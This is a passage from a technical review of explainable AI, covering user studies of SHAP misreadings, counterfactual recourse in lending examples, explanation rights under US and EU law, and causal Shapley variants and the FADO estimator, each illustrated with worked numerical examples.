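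*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) suggests that people rarely notice when an explanation cannot be used to answer their question. The study interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could use SHAP scores to pick out the features that counted most, but four also thought a negative score showed which way to change the feature. One said of three features with negative scores that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a negative score does not imply which way a feature should change.

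Seven of the nine people assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original prediction. Seeing several kinds of explanation at once did not reliably help. People tended to settle on the one they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm what they already thought.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Some saw SHAP scores, and others saw curves showing how the prediction would change as one input varied. Some of the test questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the right response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Two groups had first practised with a chatbot, which they could not use during the test.

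| Preparation | SHAP: answerable questions | SHAP: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 68% | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 80% | 66% | 61% |

The figures are shares of correct responses. Scores on the answerable questions rose as well, so the chatbots had not simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" every time. Even with the better chatbot, people missed at least a third of the unanswerable questions. All the questions were about the model, so the study does not show how often people would mistake a score for a cause of repayment.

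### A field experiment with employment counsellors

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied real decisions by counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union, who have to judge how likely each newly registered person is to stay out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres used an XGBoost model that rated this risk as low, medium or high. At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw a list of six features that SHAP identified as contributing to the rating. At the other three, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the probability behind it. All of them could override the model. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

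The researchers used the centres without explanations to look for a feature on which counsellors and the model disagreed, and found that college education was one. Other things equal, the model tended to rate graduates as higher risks, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When the list of six features did not include college education, counsellors who saw the list were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not see it. When the list included college education, they were 13.9 points less accurate than counsellors in the other centres were on cases where the list would have included it.

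Wan and colleagues attribute this to what they call causal overattribution, in which people treat a model's predictions as if they expressed beliefs about what causes what. On their account, a counsellor who sees college education listed as a reason for high risk focuses on that seemingly wrong claim, pays less attention to the rest of the case, and so gives education too much weight. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what counsellors believed about causes. They may instead have lost confidence in a model that appeared to make an obvious mistake.

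The counsellors may have been right that a degree helps people find work, but still wrong about the forecast. Graduates who register as unemployed despite their degree may tend to have some other difficulty. In the earlier simulation, the same kind of selection made older hospital patients less likely to have kidney disease. A counsellor who overrides the forecast because degrees help people get jobs is answering a causal question when the task is prediction.

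The researchers also report that most of the loss came from cases in which counsellors overrode the model. That comparison is hard to interpret because the jobseekers whose ratings were overridden were not comparable between the two groups of centres. The lists could reduce accuracy only by changing which high-risk ratings counsellors overrode, since once a counsellor has kept or overridden a rating, the accuracy of that decision depends only on what happens to the jobseeker.

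Another weakness of the design is that the researchers randomised job centres, not counsellors. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, attributes this to technical limitations and argues that the centres were comparable. But there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a chance difference in how the centres treated graduates could explain part of the result. Wan and colleagues also accept that disagreement could improve decisions elsewhere, if counsellors know something the model does not.

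### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

"Had your income been higher, we would have granted the loan" is a counterfactual explanation, which applies a but-for test to the model's inputs. To find one, software typically searches for the smallest change to the inputs that produces the desired output. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, traces the approach to Wachter and colleagues, who wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. The difference between changing a model's input and changing a person's circumstances matters most for advice on what to change, known as recourse.

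Suppose that another lender forecasts how much an applicant will repay, in thousands of dollars, with the score

$$f = 2 \times \text{income} + \text{savings}.$$

It approves anyone who scores at least 115. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 scores 80 + 25 = 105. People at this bank save half of any extra income, so

$$\text{savings} := 0.5 \times \text{income} + \text{other influences}.$$

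Adding 1 to the income entry raises the score by 2, but if the applicant actually earns 1 more, savings also grow by 0.5 and the score rises by 2.5. The applicant is 10 points short. The counterfactual explanation changes only the income entry, so its target income is 45, a raise of 5. A raise of 4 would be enough once the extra savings have built up.

Here, ignoring the link only makes the advice too demanding. With a different link, the advice could fail. Suppose the better-paid jobs are all in an expensive city, so each extra unit of income reduces savings by half a unit. A raise of 5 then adds 10 points for income and subtracts 2.5 for savings. An applicant who moves there and gets the raise described in the explanation is still rejected, with a score of 112.5.

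Now suppose the lender adds another input, whether the applicant rents a safety deposit box. Family wealth, which the lender does not record, makes people more likely to rent a box and also helps them repay. Among people with the same income and savings, those with a box repay 10 more on average, so the model adds 10 points for a box. Income and savings affect repayment just as their weights suggest, but the box itself has no effect on it.

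| Change | Score if only the input changes | Score if the applicant makes the change | Repayment if the applicant makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 4 | +8 | +10 | +10 |
| Savings up by 10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Box rented | +10 | +10 | 0 |

All three changes would get the applicant approved. Renting a box is surely the easiest, so software that looks for the easiest change would recommend it. The lender would then expect 115 from someone who will repay 105 on average. If many rejected applicants took the advice, box renters would no longer be noticeably wealthier than anyone else. The lender would probably drop the extra points when it next retrained the model, and the advice would no longer work for people who acted on it after that.

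### Explaining a model and guiding an action

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that the right explanation depends on its purpose. Feature attributions are appropriate for auditing a model or deciding whether to trust it, because those tasks require knowing why the model gave a certain output for a certain input. Deciding how to act requires knowing what an action would lead to, and that takes a causal model of the world as well as the predictive model.

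One example adapts the loan case of Karimi and colleagues. A bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30 percent of income plus an initial deposit, and customers with savings above a million take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a model trained on the bank's records might learn to predict approval from the box alone. "You have a box" would then fully explain such a prediction. It would be absurd advice, though, because the bank's rule ignores boxes. Savings of 45,001 would guarantee a loan whatever the applicant earns.

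Advice can be bad even when the causal structure is known. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 suffice. If the applicant changes nothing else, these produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough for approval. But the applicant may conclude that savings do not matter and spend 20,000 of them. The total then drops to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan. Beckers therefore proposes that an explanation meant to guide action should also list the variables that the person must not interfere with. Not interfering with a variable differs from holding it fixed, because the applicant's savings may still grow with income.

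Many methods avoid the problem by assuming that no input affects another. Beckers shows that this assumption makes several distinct causal notions indistinguishable. That is convenient, but the assumption rarely holds. His own analysis assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which he admits is hard to obtain.

An explanation can be about causes without giving advice. Baron is interested in what caused the model to give one output rather than another, which he separates from how the real features affect one another and from what a person can control. An applicant's age may have caused the rejection in Baron's sense, although nobody can lower it.

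### Recourse from a causal model

Karimi and colleagues turned the distinction into a method. Their version of recourse searches over actions instead of input values:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(x^{do(a)}\bigr)\ge t.$$

Here $t$ is the threshold for approval, and $x^{do(a)}$ stands for the features this particular applicant would have after taking action $a$. For the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25, the calculation has three steps:

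1. Work out the part of the savings that income does not explain: 25 − 0.5 × 40 = 5. This stands for the applicant's own habits and circumstances, which the action leaves alone.
2. Replace the equation for income with the new value, 44.
3. Recompute the savings as 0.5 × 44 + 5 = 27, and the score as 88 + 27 = 115.

This answer depends on the equation for savings. If people save 20 percent of extra income instead of the half it assumes, a raise of 4 adds only 8.8 points and the applicant is rejected again. An adviser who is sure only that savings will not fall could recommend the full raise of 5, which is enough however much of it the applicant saves. So the input-based advice can be a sensible fallback, provided someone has checked the direction of the side effects.

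A correct causal model of the features does not rule out the deposit box, because the condition in the formula concerns the score. König and colleagues object that recommending such actions amounts to recommending that people fool the predictor. Their alternative puts the condition on the outcome, so that the person must have a high enough probability of truly qualifying after the action:

$$P(\text{qualifies}\mid x,\ do(a))\ge\gamma.$$

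The lender chooses $\gamma$. If "qualifies" means being able to repay 115, renting a box does not help, but the raise and the extra savings do. König and colleagues give two versions of the calculation. One uses full structural equations and applies to an individual, while the other needs only the causal graph and gives an average for similar people.

Applicants want approval as well as improvement, and a person could improve without their score rising. König and colleagues therefore also ask lenders to use a model that stays accurate after people have acted on the advice, so that those who improve get approved. The lender above meets this condition for a raise, where the score and the expected repayment both reach 115, but not for the box.

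This protects lenders from gaming and borrowers from loans they cannot repay, but it requires knowing what makes people repay, which observational records seldom show. An applicant may also prefer the easiest way to get approved, even if it does not make them more likely to repay. A lender that does not disclose that option protects the accuracy of its forecasts as well as the applicant.

### What the law requires lenders to explain

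In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision, which must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must disclose the factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

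For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In an additive score, those shortfalls are the interventional Shapley values, with all applicants as the reference. American law therefore accepts a feature attribution as an explanation, at least for simple scorecards. The lender must truthfully report what it used, but the law doesn't require it to say what would make the applicant more likely to repay. The lender with the deposit-box feature could truthfully list the missing box as a principal reason.

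Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, is broader but vaguer. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

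Explaining the system's role arguably involves a causal claim, because a reader would want to know whether the official would have decided differently without the model. But this claim is about the decision. The wording does not require the lender to say what the applicant should change or whether the features affect repayment.

It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems apply to the Annex III group only from 2 December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application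 dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right formally applies already. A lender could still argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until the classification rules take effect.

According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, the right to explanation will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an older right in EU data protection law. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

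Challenging a decision can require less causal knowledge than changing the next one. Suppose a clerk mistyped the applicant's income as 40 when it is really 45. The savings entry of 25 is correct, so fixing the income entry raises the score by 2 for each unit, from 105 to 115. The complaint depends only on the effect of changing that one input, so nobody needs to know how income affects savings.

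## Attribution methods that use a causal model

In the example with two warning signs, the bank's model ignores overdrafts and refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and the two signs match in 90 percent of applicants. For an applicant with both signs, the overdraft scores 0 with the interventional value function and 0.20 with the conditional one. Neither score depends on whether overdrafts cause missed payments, which the applicant would need to know before paying off the overdraft. Several methods add causal knowledge of this kind to the Shapley calculation. They differ in how much they need, from a rough order of the features to complete equations, and in whether their scores describe the prediction or the outcome.

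### Adding causes before effects

Asymmetric Shapley values require the least knowledge. Instead of averaging over every order in which the features can be added, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including }i)-v(\text{features before }i)\bigr].$$

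Here $\pi$ is an order and $w(\pi)$ is its weight, which is zero for any order that puts an effect before its cause. The value function is the conditional one.

If overdrafts cause missed payments, the only remaining order puts the overdraft first. Learning about the overdraft raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the overdraft gets 0.40 and the missed payment gets the remaining 0.10. If missed payments cause overdrafts, the missed payment comes first and gets the full 0.50.

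The scores still add up to the right total, but the method no longer satisfies symmetry, the rule that features that contribute equally must get equal scores. Frye, Rowat and Feige consider this an advantage. If one feature determines another, the two contain the same information, and an analyst may want to credit only the cause.

An analyst can compute asymmetric Shapley values without knowing the whole causal graph. Researchers trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and specified only that age, sex, race and native country causally precede the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

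Reversing the order can help to test for discrimination. Suppose a college accepts that men and women apply to different departments, some of which are harder to get into, but does not want gender to affect admission in any other way. The analyst adds department first and then checks whether gender still contributes anything. This test can wrongly suggest discrimination, because department may be a collider. If gender and test scores both influence which department applicants choose, the two will be correlated within each department even if they are unrelated overall. Gender could then get a nonzero attribution even when the model uses only department and test scores, unless the analyst also adds test scores before gender.

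Knowing the order also does not separate causes from confounders. If losing a job causes both warning signs, neither sign precedes the other, so the method uses the ordinary conditional scores. The overdraft gets 0.20 even though clearing it would not change the prediction.

### Real-world interventions in the value function

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, keep all the orders and change the value function to

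$$v(T)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_T=x_T)].$$

The intervention here is on the applicant's circumstances, not on the model's inputs, so anything that depends on those circumstances changes too.

For the applicant with two warning signs, only $v(\{\text{overdraft}\})$ depends on the causal structure. If overdrafts cause missed payments and the two have no common cause, overdrawing everyone's account would lead 90 percent of people to miss a payment. The overdraft's score is then

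$$\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.20.$$

If missed payments cause overdrafts, overdrawing everyone's account would leave the share of missed payments at 50 percent. The value is then 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the overdraft gets a score of 0.

| Causal structure | Causal score: missed payment | Causal score: overdraft | Asymmetric score: missed payment | Asymmetric score: overdraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
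| Overdrafts cause missed payments | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Missed payments cause overdrafts | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Losing a job causes both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Heskes and colleagues also divide each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the model's output when the feature takes its actual value and the unknown features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In the first row of the table, the overdraft's score of 0.20 is entirely indirect because the model never uses the overdraft, and the missed payment's 0.30 is entirely direct. Interventional Shapley values include only direct effects.

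Another of their examples concerns bicycle rentals on two days, one in winter and one in autumn, both at 13 degrees. For illustration, suppose that a model forecasts 100 rentals per degree and ignores the season, and that the temperature averages 11 degrees over the year, 4 in winter and 14 in autumn. The model forecasts 1,300 rentals for each day, 200 above its average for the year.

| Method | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
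|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +200 | 0 | +200 |
| Causal | −350 | +550 | +150 | +50 |
| Asymmetric | −700 | +900 | +300 | −100 |

The interventional scores are the same for both days, although 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn. The other two methods reflect this difference. The asymmetric scores first credit the season for its typical temperature, then credit the temperature for how far the day departs from it. The causal scores average the results of this order and the reverse order. Heskes and colleagues say the better choice depends on the context, since people often credit the root cause in a chain of events but may also weigh several scenarios.

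They also point out a disadvantage of asymmetric scores, which can change when the analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength. In the earlier fraud check, which flags applications with exactly one of two boxes ticked, suppose that half of applicants tick each box, independently. For a flagged application, each box scores 0.25. If the analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from the first box to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first box and 0.50 for the second, even though the data and the model are unchanged. The causal scores stay at 0.25 each.

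Causal scores still depend on the direction of some arrows in the graph. If an analyst mistakenly reverses the arrow between overdrafts and missed payments, the overdraft's score changes from 0.20 to 0. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the calculation, because both graphs fit the records perfectly and both sets of scores add up to 0.50.

Even with the right causal graph, attribution scores describe only effects on the prediction. The lender in the previous section gave applicants 10 points for having a safety deposit box, although the box had no effect on repayment. A causal Shapley value would correctly credit the box with raising the credit score, but an applicant could mistake this for an effect on repayment.

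A related method, do-Shapley, attributes the real outcome instead of the model's output, so its value function is $E[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]$. Flaxman and colleagues gave do-Shapley and causal Shapley values the true equations of simulated systems, then compared the scores with each feature's real effect on the outcome. Across five kinds of system, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.98 for do-Shapley and 0.52 to 0.77 for causal Shapley values. Even with complete causal knowledge, then, scores for a prediction were not a good guide to effects on the outcome. When the equations are unknown, an analyst has to estimate them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) does this by fitting a causal model to the data.

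Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that existing Shapley methods can mislead even when the causal graph is right, because they give credit to features. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on the arrows between features.

### What would have happened in one case

Causal Shapley values average over everyone who might have the applicant's features, so they can credit a feature that made no difference to this applicant. The counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues are meant to prevent this. The calculation has three steps:

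1. Use everything observed about the case to infer which noise values it could have had.
2. Draw another case at random and copy its values for a set of features $T$ into the original case. Let anything that depends on those features respond, keep the noise the same, and record how much $Y$ changes. Average this over the possible noise values and the randomly drawn cases.
3. Use that average as the value function and calculate Shapley values as usual.

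$Y$ can be a model's prediction or a real outcome. If $Y$ is the prediction and no feature affects another, the result equals the interventional Shapley values.

Lee and colleagues set three requirements for an attribution and prove that their method meets them:

- **Causal admissibility:** a feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed $Y$ in any situation consistent with what was observed.
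- **Explanatory power:** a feature gets a nonzero score whenever some admissible method would give it one. Their proof allows exceptions in rare systems where effects cancel exactly.
- **Causal normality:** an unusual cause gets more credit than a common one with the same effect.

They illustrate normality with a forest fire that needs both lightning and oxygen. If lightning is present in 1 percent of cases and oxygen in 99 percent, lightning gets a score of 0.985 and oxygen gets 0.005.

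Admissibility is the requirement that causal Shapley values fail. Consider an applicant whose account is overdrawn but who has not missed a payment, so the model predicts approval. Suppose that overdrafts affect missed payments, and that people fall into these groups:

| When the person misses a payment | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Only if overdrawn | 80% | 90% |
| Whether overdrawn or not | 10% | 0 |
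| Never | 10% | 0 |
| Only if not overdrawn | 0 | 10% |

In world A, the applicant must be someone who never misses a payment, so the overdraft made no difference and its counterfactual score is 0. In world B, the applicant must be someone who would have missed a payment without the overdraft. The overdraft prevented this, perhaps because the bank sends reminders to overdrawn customers, so its score is −0.25. The causal Shapley value is +0.20 in both worlds because overdrafts make refusal more likely on average.

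The two worlds have the same causal graph and produce the same records. They would also give the same results in a randomised experiment, in which 90 percent of overdrawn people and 10 percent of the rest would miss a payment. The counterfactual score depends on how each kind of person would respond, which the analyst cannot learn from the graph or the experiment.

One of the experiments by Lee and colleagues has the same structure. They trained two networks to tell whether the person in a photograph has an open mouth. The first learned from ordinary photographs, where smiling people's mouths are open more often, and the second from data weighted so that smiling and an open mouth were unrelated. The researchers reasoned that for a man smiling with his mouth closed, the smile should not have affected the second network's answer, because smiling can only make an open mouth more likely. The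 observational and interventional methods gave the smile a positive score for both networks. The counterfactual score was positive for the first network and indistinguishable from zero for the second. This result supports the counterfactual method only if one accepts the researchers' reasoning, which defined the right answer.

The May 2025 version of their work also contains an "explanatory impossibility theorem", which states that for yes-or-no variables, complete observational data give no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. This is slightly too strong. With a single feature, the value for a case that has both the feature and the outcome is the share of cases without the feature, multiplied by the probability that this case would not have had the outcome without the feature. The data show the share, so the value can't exceed it, but the probability could be anything from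 0 to 1. In the May 2026 revision, *Improving causal explanations*, Flaxman and colleagues describe the theorem more broadly, as showing that no method, including SHAP, can meet all the requirements without causal assumptions.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. The paper adds a fourth requirement, that actions with larger effects get more credit. In a simple test, the agent's last action determines the reward on one branch, and a coin toss determines it on the other. The method correctly gives the last action no credit on the coin-toss branch.

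To compute the scores, they assume that the noise after one action is independent of the noise that would have followed a different action. This assumption doesn't harm training, because every such task has a version with independent noise and the same best strategy. But it doesn't show what would have happened in a particular case. Under the same assumption, the overdraft in the example above would score −0.025, which is wrong in both world A and world B.

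### Why breakfast seems to protect against diabetes

Conditional Shapley values can suggest that eating carbohydrates makes diabetes less likely, even if the two are unrelated. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use an example in which a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, $G$, to test for diabetes, $Y$, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading follows

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

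where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrates in the breakfast and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, independently of what they ate.

For patients with a reading of 130, the equation implies that the probability of diabetes is 99 percent if they ate 20 units of carbohydrates, 21 percent if they ate 60, and less than 0.1 percent if they ate 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. Glucose is a collider of breakfast and diabetes, so holding it fixed creates a negative correlation between them.

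This correlation affects the Shapley calculation when carbohydrates are added after glucose. For the patient who ate 100 units, the probability of diabetes then falls from 18 percent, given glucose alone, to almost zero. When carbohydrates are added first, the probability doesn't change. The average of the two contributions is −0.09.

Martin and Haufe's method, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, treats the feature that gets the score differently from the features that are already known, which they call the context. The analyst observes the feature but intervenes on the context. If $T$ is the context, the contribution of feature $i$ is

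$$E[Y\mid X_i,do(X_T)]-E[Y\mid do(X_T)].$$

Setting the glucose level by intervention removes the arrows from breakfast and diabetes to glucose. The level then contains no information about either, so a large breakfast no longer explains away a high level. The probability of diabetes stays at 15 percent whatever the patient ate, so carbohydrates get an attribution score of zero.

| | Conditional Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
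|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates | −0.09 | 0 |
| Glucose | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The method's scores do not add up to the change they are supposed to explain, so it loses one of the main properties of Shapley values. The patient's probability of diabetes is 0.15 below average, but the scores account for only 0.06. This happens because each feature is observed in one step and set by intervention in another, so one step no longer ends at the value where the next begins.

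The zero means only that breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. The model should still use breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. Among people with the same diabetes status, half of the variation in glucose comes from carbohydrates, so a doctor who knows what the patient ate can interpret the reading much better.

The cc-Shapley value of a feature also does not measure the effect of changing that feature. In this example, glucose gets credit even though the reading is a consequence of diabetes and lowering it would not cure anyone. Martin and Haufe considered intervening on the feature as well as the context, but rejected this because every score in the example would then be zero. Those scores would be correct if the goal were to prevent diabetes rather than diagnose it.

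Their more complex simulation includes body mass index, current glucose and average blood sugar. A high body mass index was associated with more diabetes overall, but its conditional scores were negative. Its cc-Shapley scores were positive. On real measurements of eight proteins, conditional scores for the protein PKC were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley kept the slight positive relationship that appears when PKC is considered alone. The protein data contain no correct scores to compare with, so this result shows that the methods differ but not which is better.

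These methods depend on having the right causal graph and no hidden confounders. If an analyst wrongly assumes that carbohydrates and glucose both cause diabetes, the graph can still fit the data perfectly. But carbohydrates then get a cc-Shapley value of about −0.19 for the patient above, which makes them look twice as protective as they do under the conditional method.

### Learning the graph from a table

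Frye, Rowat and Feige note that datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features, and that analysts very rarely know the full causal model behind them. Causal discovery algorithms are designed to infer the causal graph from the data. If the data has no dates to show what came first, they have to rely on other patterns.

Some methods test for independence between variables. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works much like the FCI method described earlier but assumes no hidden common causes. GES (greedy equivalence search) instead adds and removes arrows while doing so improves a score that rewards good fit and penalises complexity. Both approaches can narrow down the possible graphs without identifying a single one. For example, if $A$ and $C$ are independent given $B$, the data could have come from $A\to B\to C$, $A\leftarrow B\leftarrow C$ or $A\leftarrow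 B\to C$. Graphs that imply the same independences, as these three do, form a Markov equivalence class.

For the two warning signs, the class includes a graph with an arrow from overdrafts to missed payments and one with the arrow reversed. An accurate report would therefore list two possible causal Shapley values for the overdraft, 0.20 and 0. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos et al., 2026) proposes methods for estimating such a list. In most settings, its explanations were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than interventional or conditional ones were, even when the algorithm had learned the wrong class. For a particular applicant, however, they may be no more accurate.

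LiNGAM can choose between the graphs in a class if the relationships are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian. In a test by Flaxman and colleagues with five features and data that met these conditions, its estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the true effects. On the same data, PC reached 0.47 and GES 0.51, both lower than the 0.62 reached by using each feature's correlation with the outcome as the estimate. With 13 features, PC fell to 0.16 and GES to 0.30. One likely reason is that PC and GES leave some arrows undirected, so getting a single effect for each feature requires a guess.

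Martin and Haufe also used LiNGAM to learn the graphs for 3,000 simulated systems with eight features. The estimated graphs were good enough for their method to remove most of the distortion due to colliders. However, the simulated relationships were linear and the noise was non-Gaussian, so the conditions were ideal for LiNGAM.

### FADO: learning to estimate effects from simulations

FADO (Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators), the method that Flaxman and colleagues developed, skips the graph. Its input is a table of observational data, and its output is an estimate of how much each feature affects the outcome in the real world. For feature $i$, the target is

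$$\tau_i=\frac{E[Y\mid do(X_i=+1)]-E[Y\mid do(X_i=-1)]}{\sigma_Y},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. This is the feature intervention effect defined earlier, divided by $\sigma_Y$. It can miss an effect that goes up and then down. If $Y=X_i^2$ plus noise, the two averages are equal and $\tau_i$ is zero.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated tables:

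1. Draw a random structural causal model from one of 11 families. Some are linear and others are not, and two include hidden confounders.
2. Use its equations to generate 512 rows of data and to compute the true effect of every feature, exactly where possible and otherwise by simulating the interventions.
3. Show the network only the table, and adjust it to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the true effects.

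Training used about 1.2 million tables with 3 to 15 features. The researchers compared FADO with other methods on 500 new simulated systems of each kind. The table gives correlations with the true effects.

| Simulated data | FADO | SHAP | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise, 5 features | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise, 5 features | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise, 13 features | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
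| Hidden confounder, 5 features | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Polynomial relationships, 5 features | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

SHAP is not designed to estimate these effects, so its correlations measure how misleading it would be to read its scores as estimates of them. LiNGAM matched or beat FADO where LiNGAM's assumptions held, but did much worse on Gaussian and polynomial data.

FADO also did well on small systems like those in the kidney-disease example. A feature that affected the outcome only through another feature, as smoking did, had an average true effect of 1.08. SHAP's score for it was 0.08 and FADO's was 0.56. For a feature that the outcome caused, SHAP's score was 0.52 and FADO's was zero. But FADO's estimates for real causes were often about half the true size, and Flaxman and colleagues recommend the method for ranking features rather than measuring their effects.

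The new systems came from the same 11 families as the training data. When the researchers took features from three real datasets and simulated only the outcome, FADO's correlations with the true effects were between 0.48 and 0.70. On the linear versions of this test, ordinary regression did slightly better.

FADO failed a test with a leaked column, meaning one that reveals the outcome. The data came from an experiment in which a retailer randomly chose which customers to email and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column that equalled the outcome plus noise. Changing this column could not make anyone visit the site, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It also missed the real effect of the email, estimating −0.01 when the experiment had found 0.22. SHAP also ranked the leaked column first. FADO had assigned zero to features caused by the outcome in the small simulated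 systems, but that success did not carry over to this dataset.

FADO made a similar mistake with a physical device whose causal relationships are known, a tunnel with coloured lights and sensors. The outcome was the reading of one light sensor. FADO gave another sensor an effect of 0.92, a larger effect than it gave any of the lights, although changing that sensor's reading has no effect on the outcome. However, FADO's own measure of uncertainty flagged this estimate as unreliable.

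Flaxman and colleagues also ran FADO on data from 124 randomised trials. Its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results. For CausalPFN, a similar network designed to estimate the effect of one chosen treatment, the correlation was 0.96. FADO's result is encouraging because it was not told which column was the treatment. But randomisation had already removed the confounding, so anyone who knew which column was the treatment could have calculated the correct answer from the same table by subtracting the untreated group's average outcome from the treated group's. The trials therefore do not test whether FADO can separate causes from confounders in ordinary records.

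### When the answer comes from the simulations

FADO reaches a correlation of 0.79 on Gaussian data, even though such data often cannot reveal the direction of an effect. Flaxman and colleagues explain that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to give the average effect across all the causal models that could have produced the table, weighted by how probable each model is. These probabilities depend on both the table and how common each kind of model was in training, which is the network's prior.

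The earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.6 shows what happens when the table cannot help. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $\tau_X$ is 1.2, because moving $X$ from −1 to +1 raises $Y$ by 2 × 0.6. If $Y$ causes $X$, then $\tau_X$ is 0. Let $p$ be the share of the prior in which $X$ is the cause. By Bayes' rule, after seeing a table $D$ the probability that $X$ is the cause is

$$\frac{p\,P(D\mid X\to Y)}{p\,P(D\mid X\to Y)+(1-p)\,P(D\mid Y\to X)}=p.$$

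Both models give every possible table the same probability, so these terms cancel and the ideal estimate is $1.2p$, regardless of the number of rows. If the simulations contain the two models equally often, the estimate is 0.6, which is wrong under both models. If $X$ is the cause in 90 percent of the simulations, the estimate is 1.08. If the simulations also include the model with a hidden common cause, and all three models appear equally often, the estimate is 0.4.

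Flaxman and colleagues prove that any estimate from the same data has a mean squared error of at least 0.36 in one of the two worlds. The average of 0.6 has an error of exactly 0.36 in both. Using the correlation instead would give an error near zero if $X$ is the cause, but 1.44 if it is not.

FADO's high average score on Gaussian systems is consistent with this. The test systems came from the same distribution as the training systems, so its guesses about causal direction were as likely to be right in testing as in training. In a hospital or a bank, nobody knows how often each kind of causal structure occurs, and the simulations may not resemble the real system.

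FADO's uncertainty intervals also do not reliably show when its estimates may be wrong. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the rows of a table, which measures how much the estimate would vary with a different sample, but not how much the causal models that fit the data differ. For real causes in Gaussian systems, the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 25 percent of the time.

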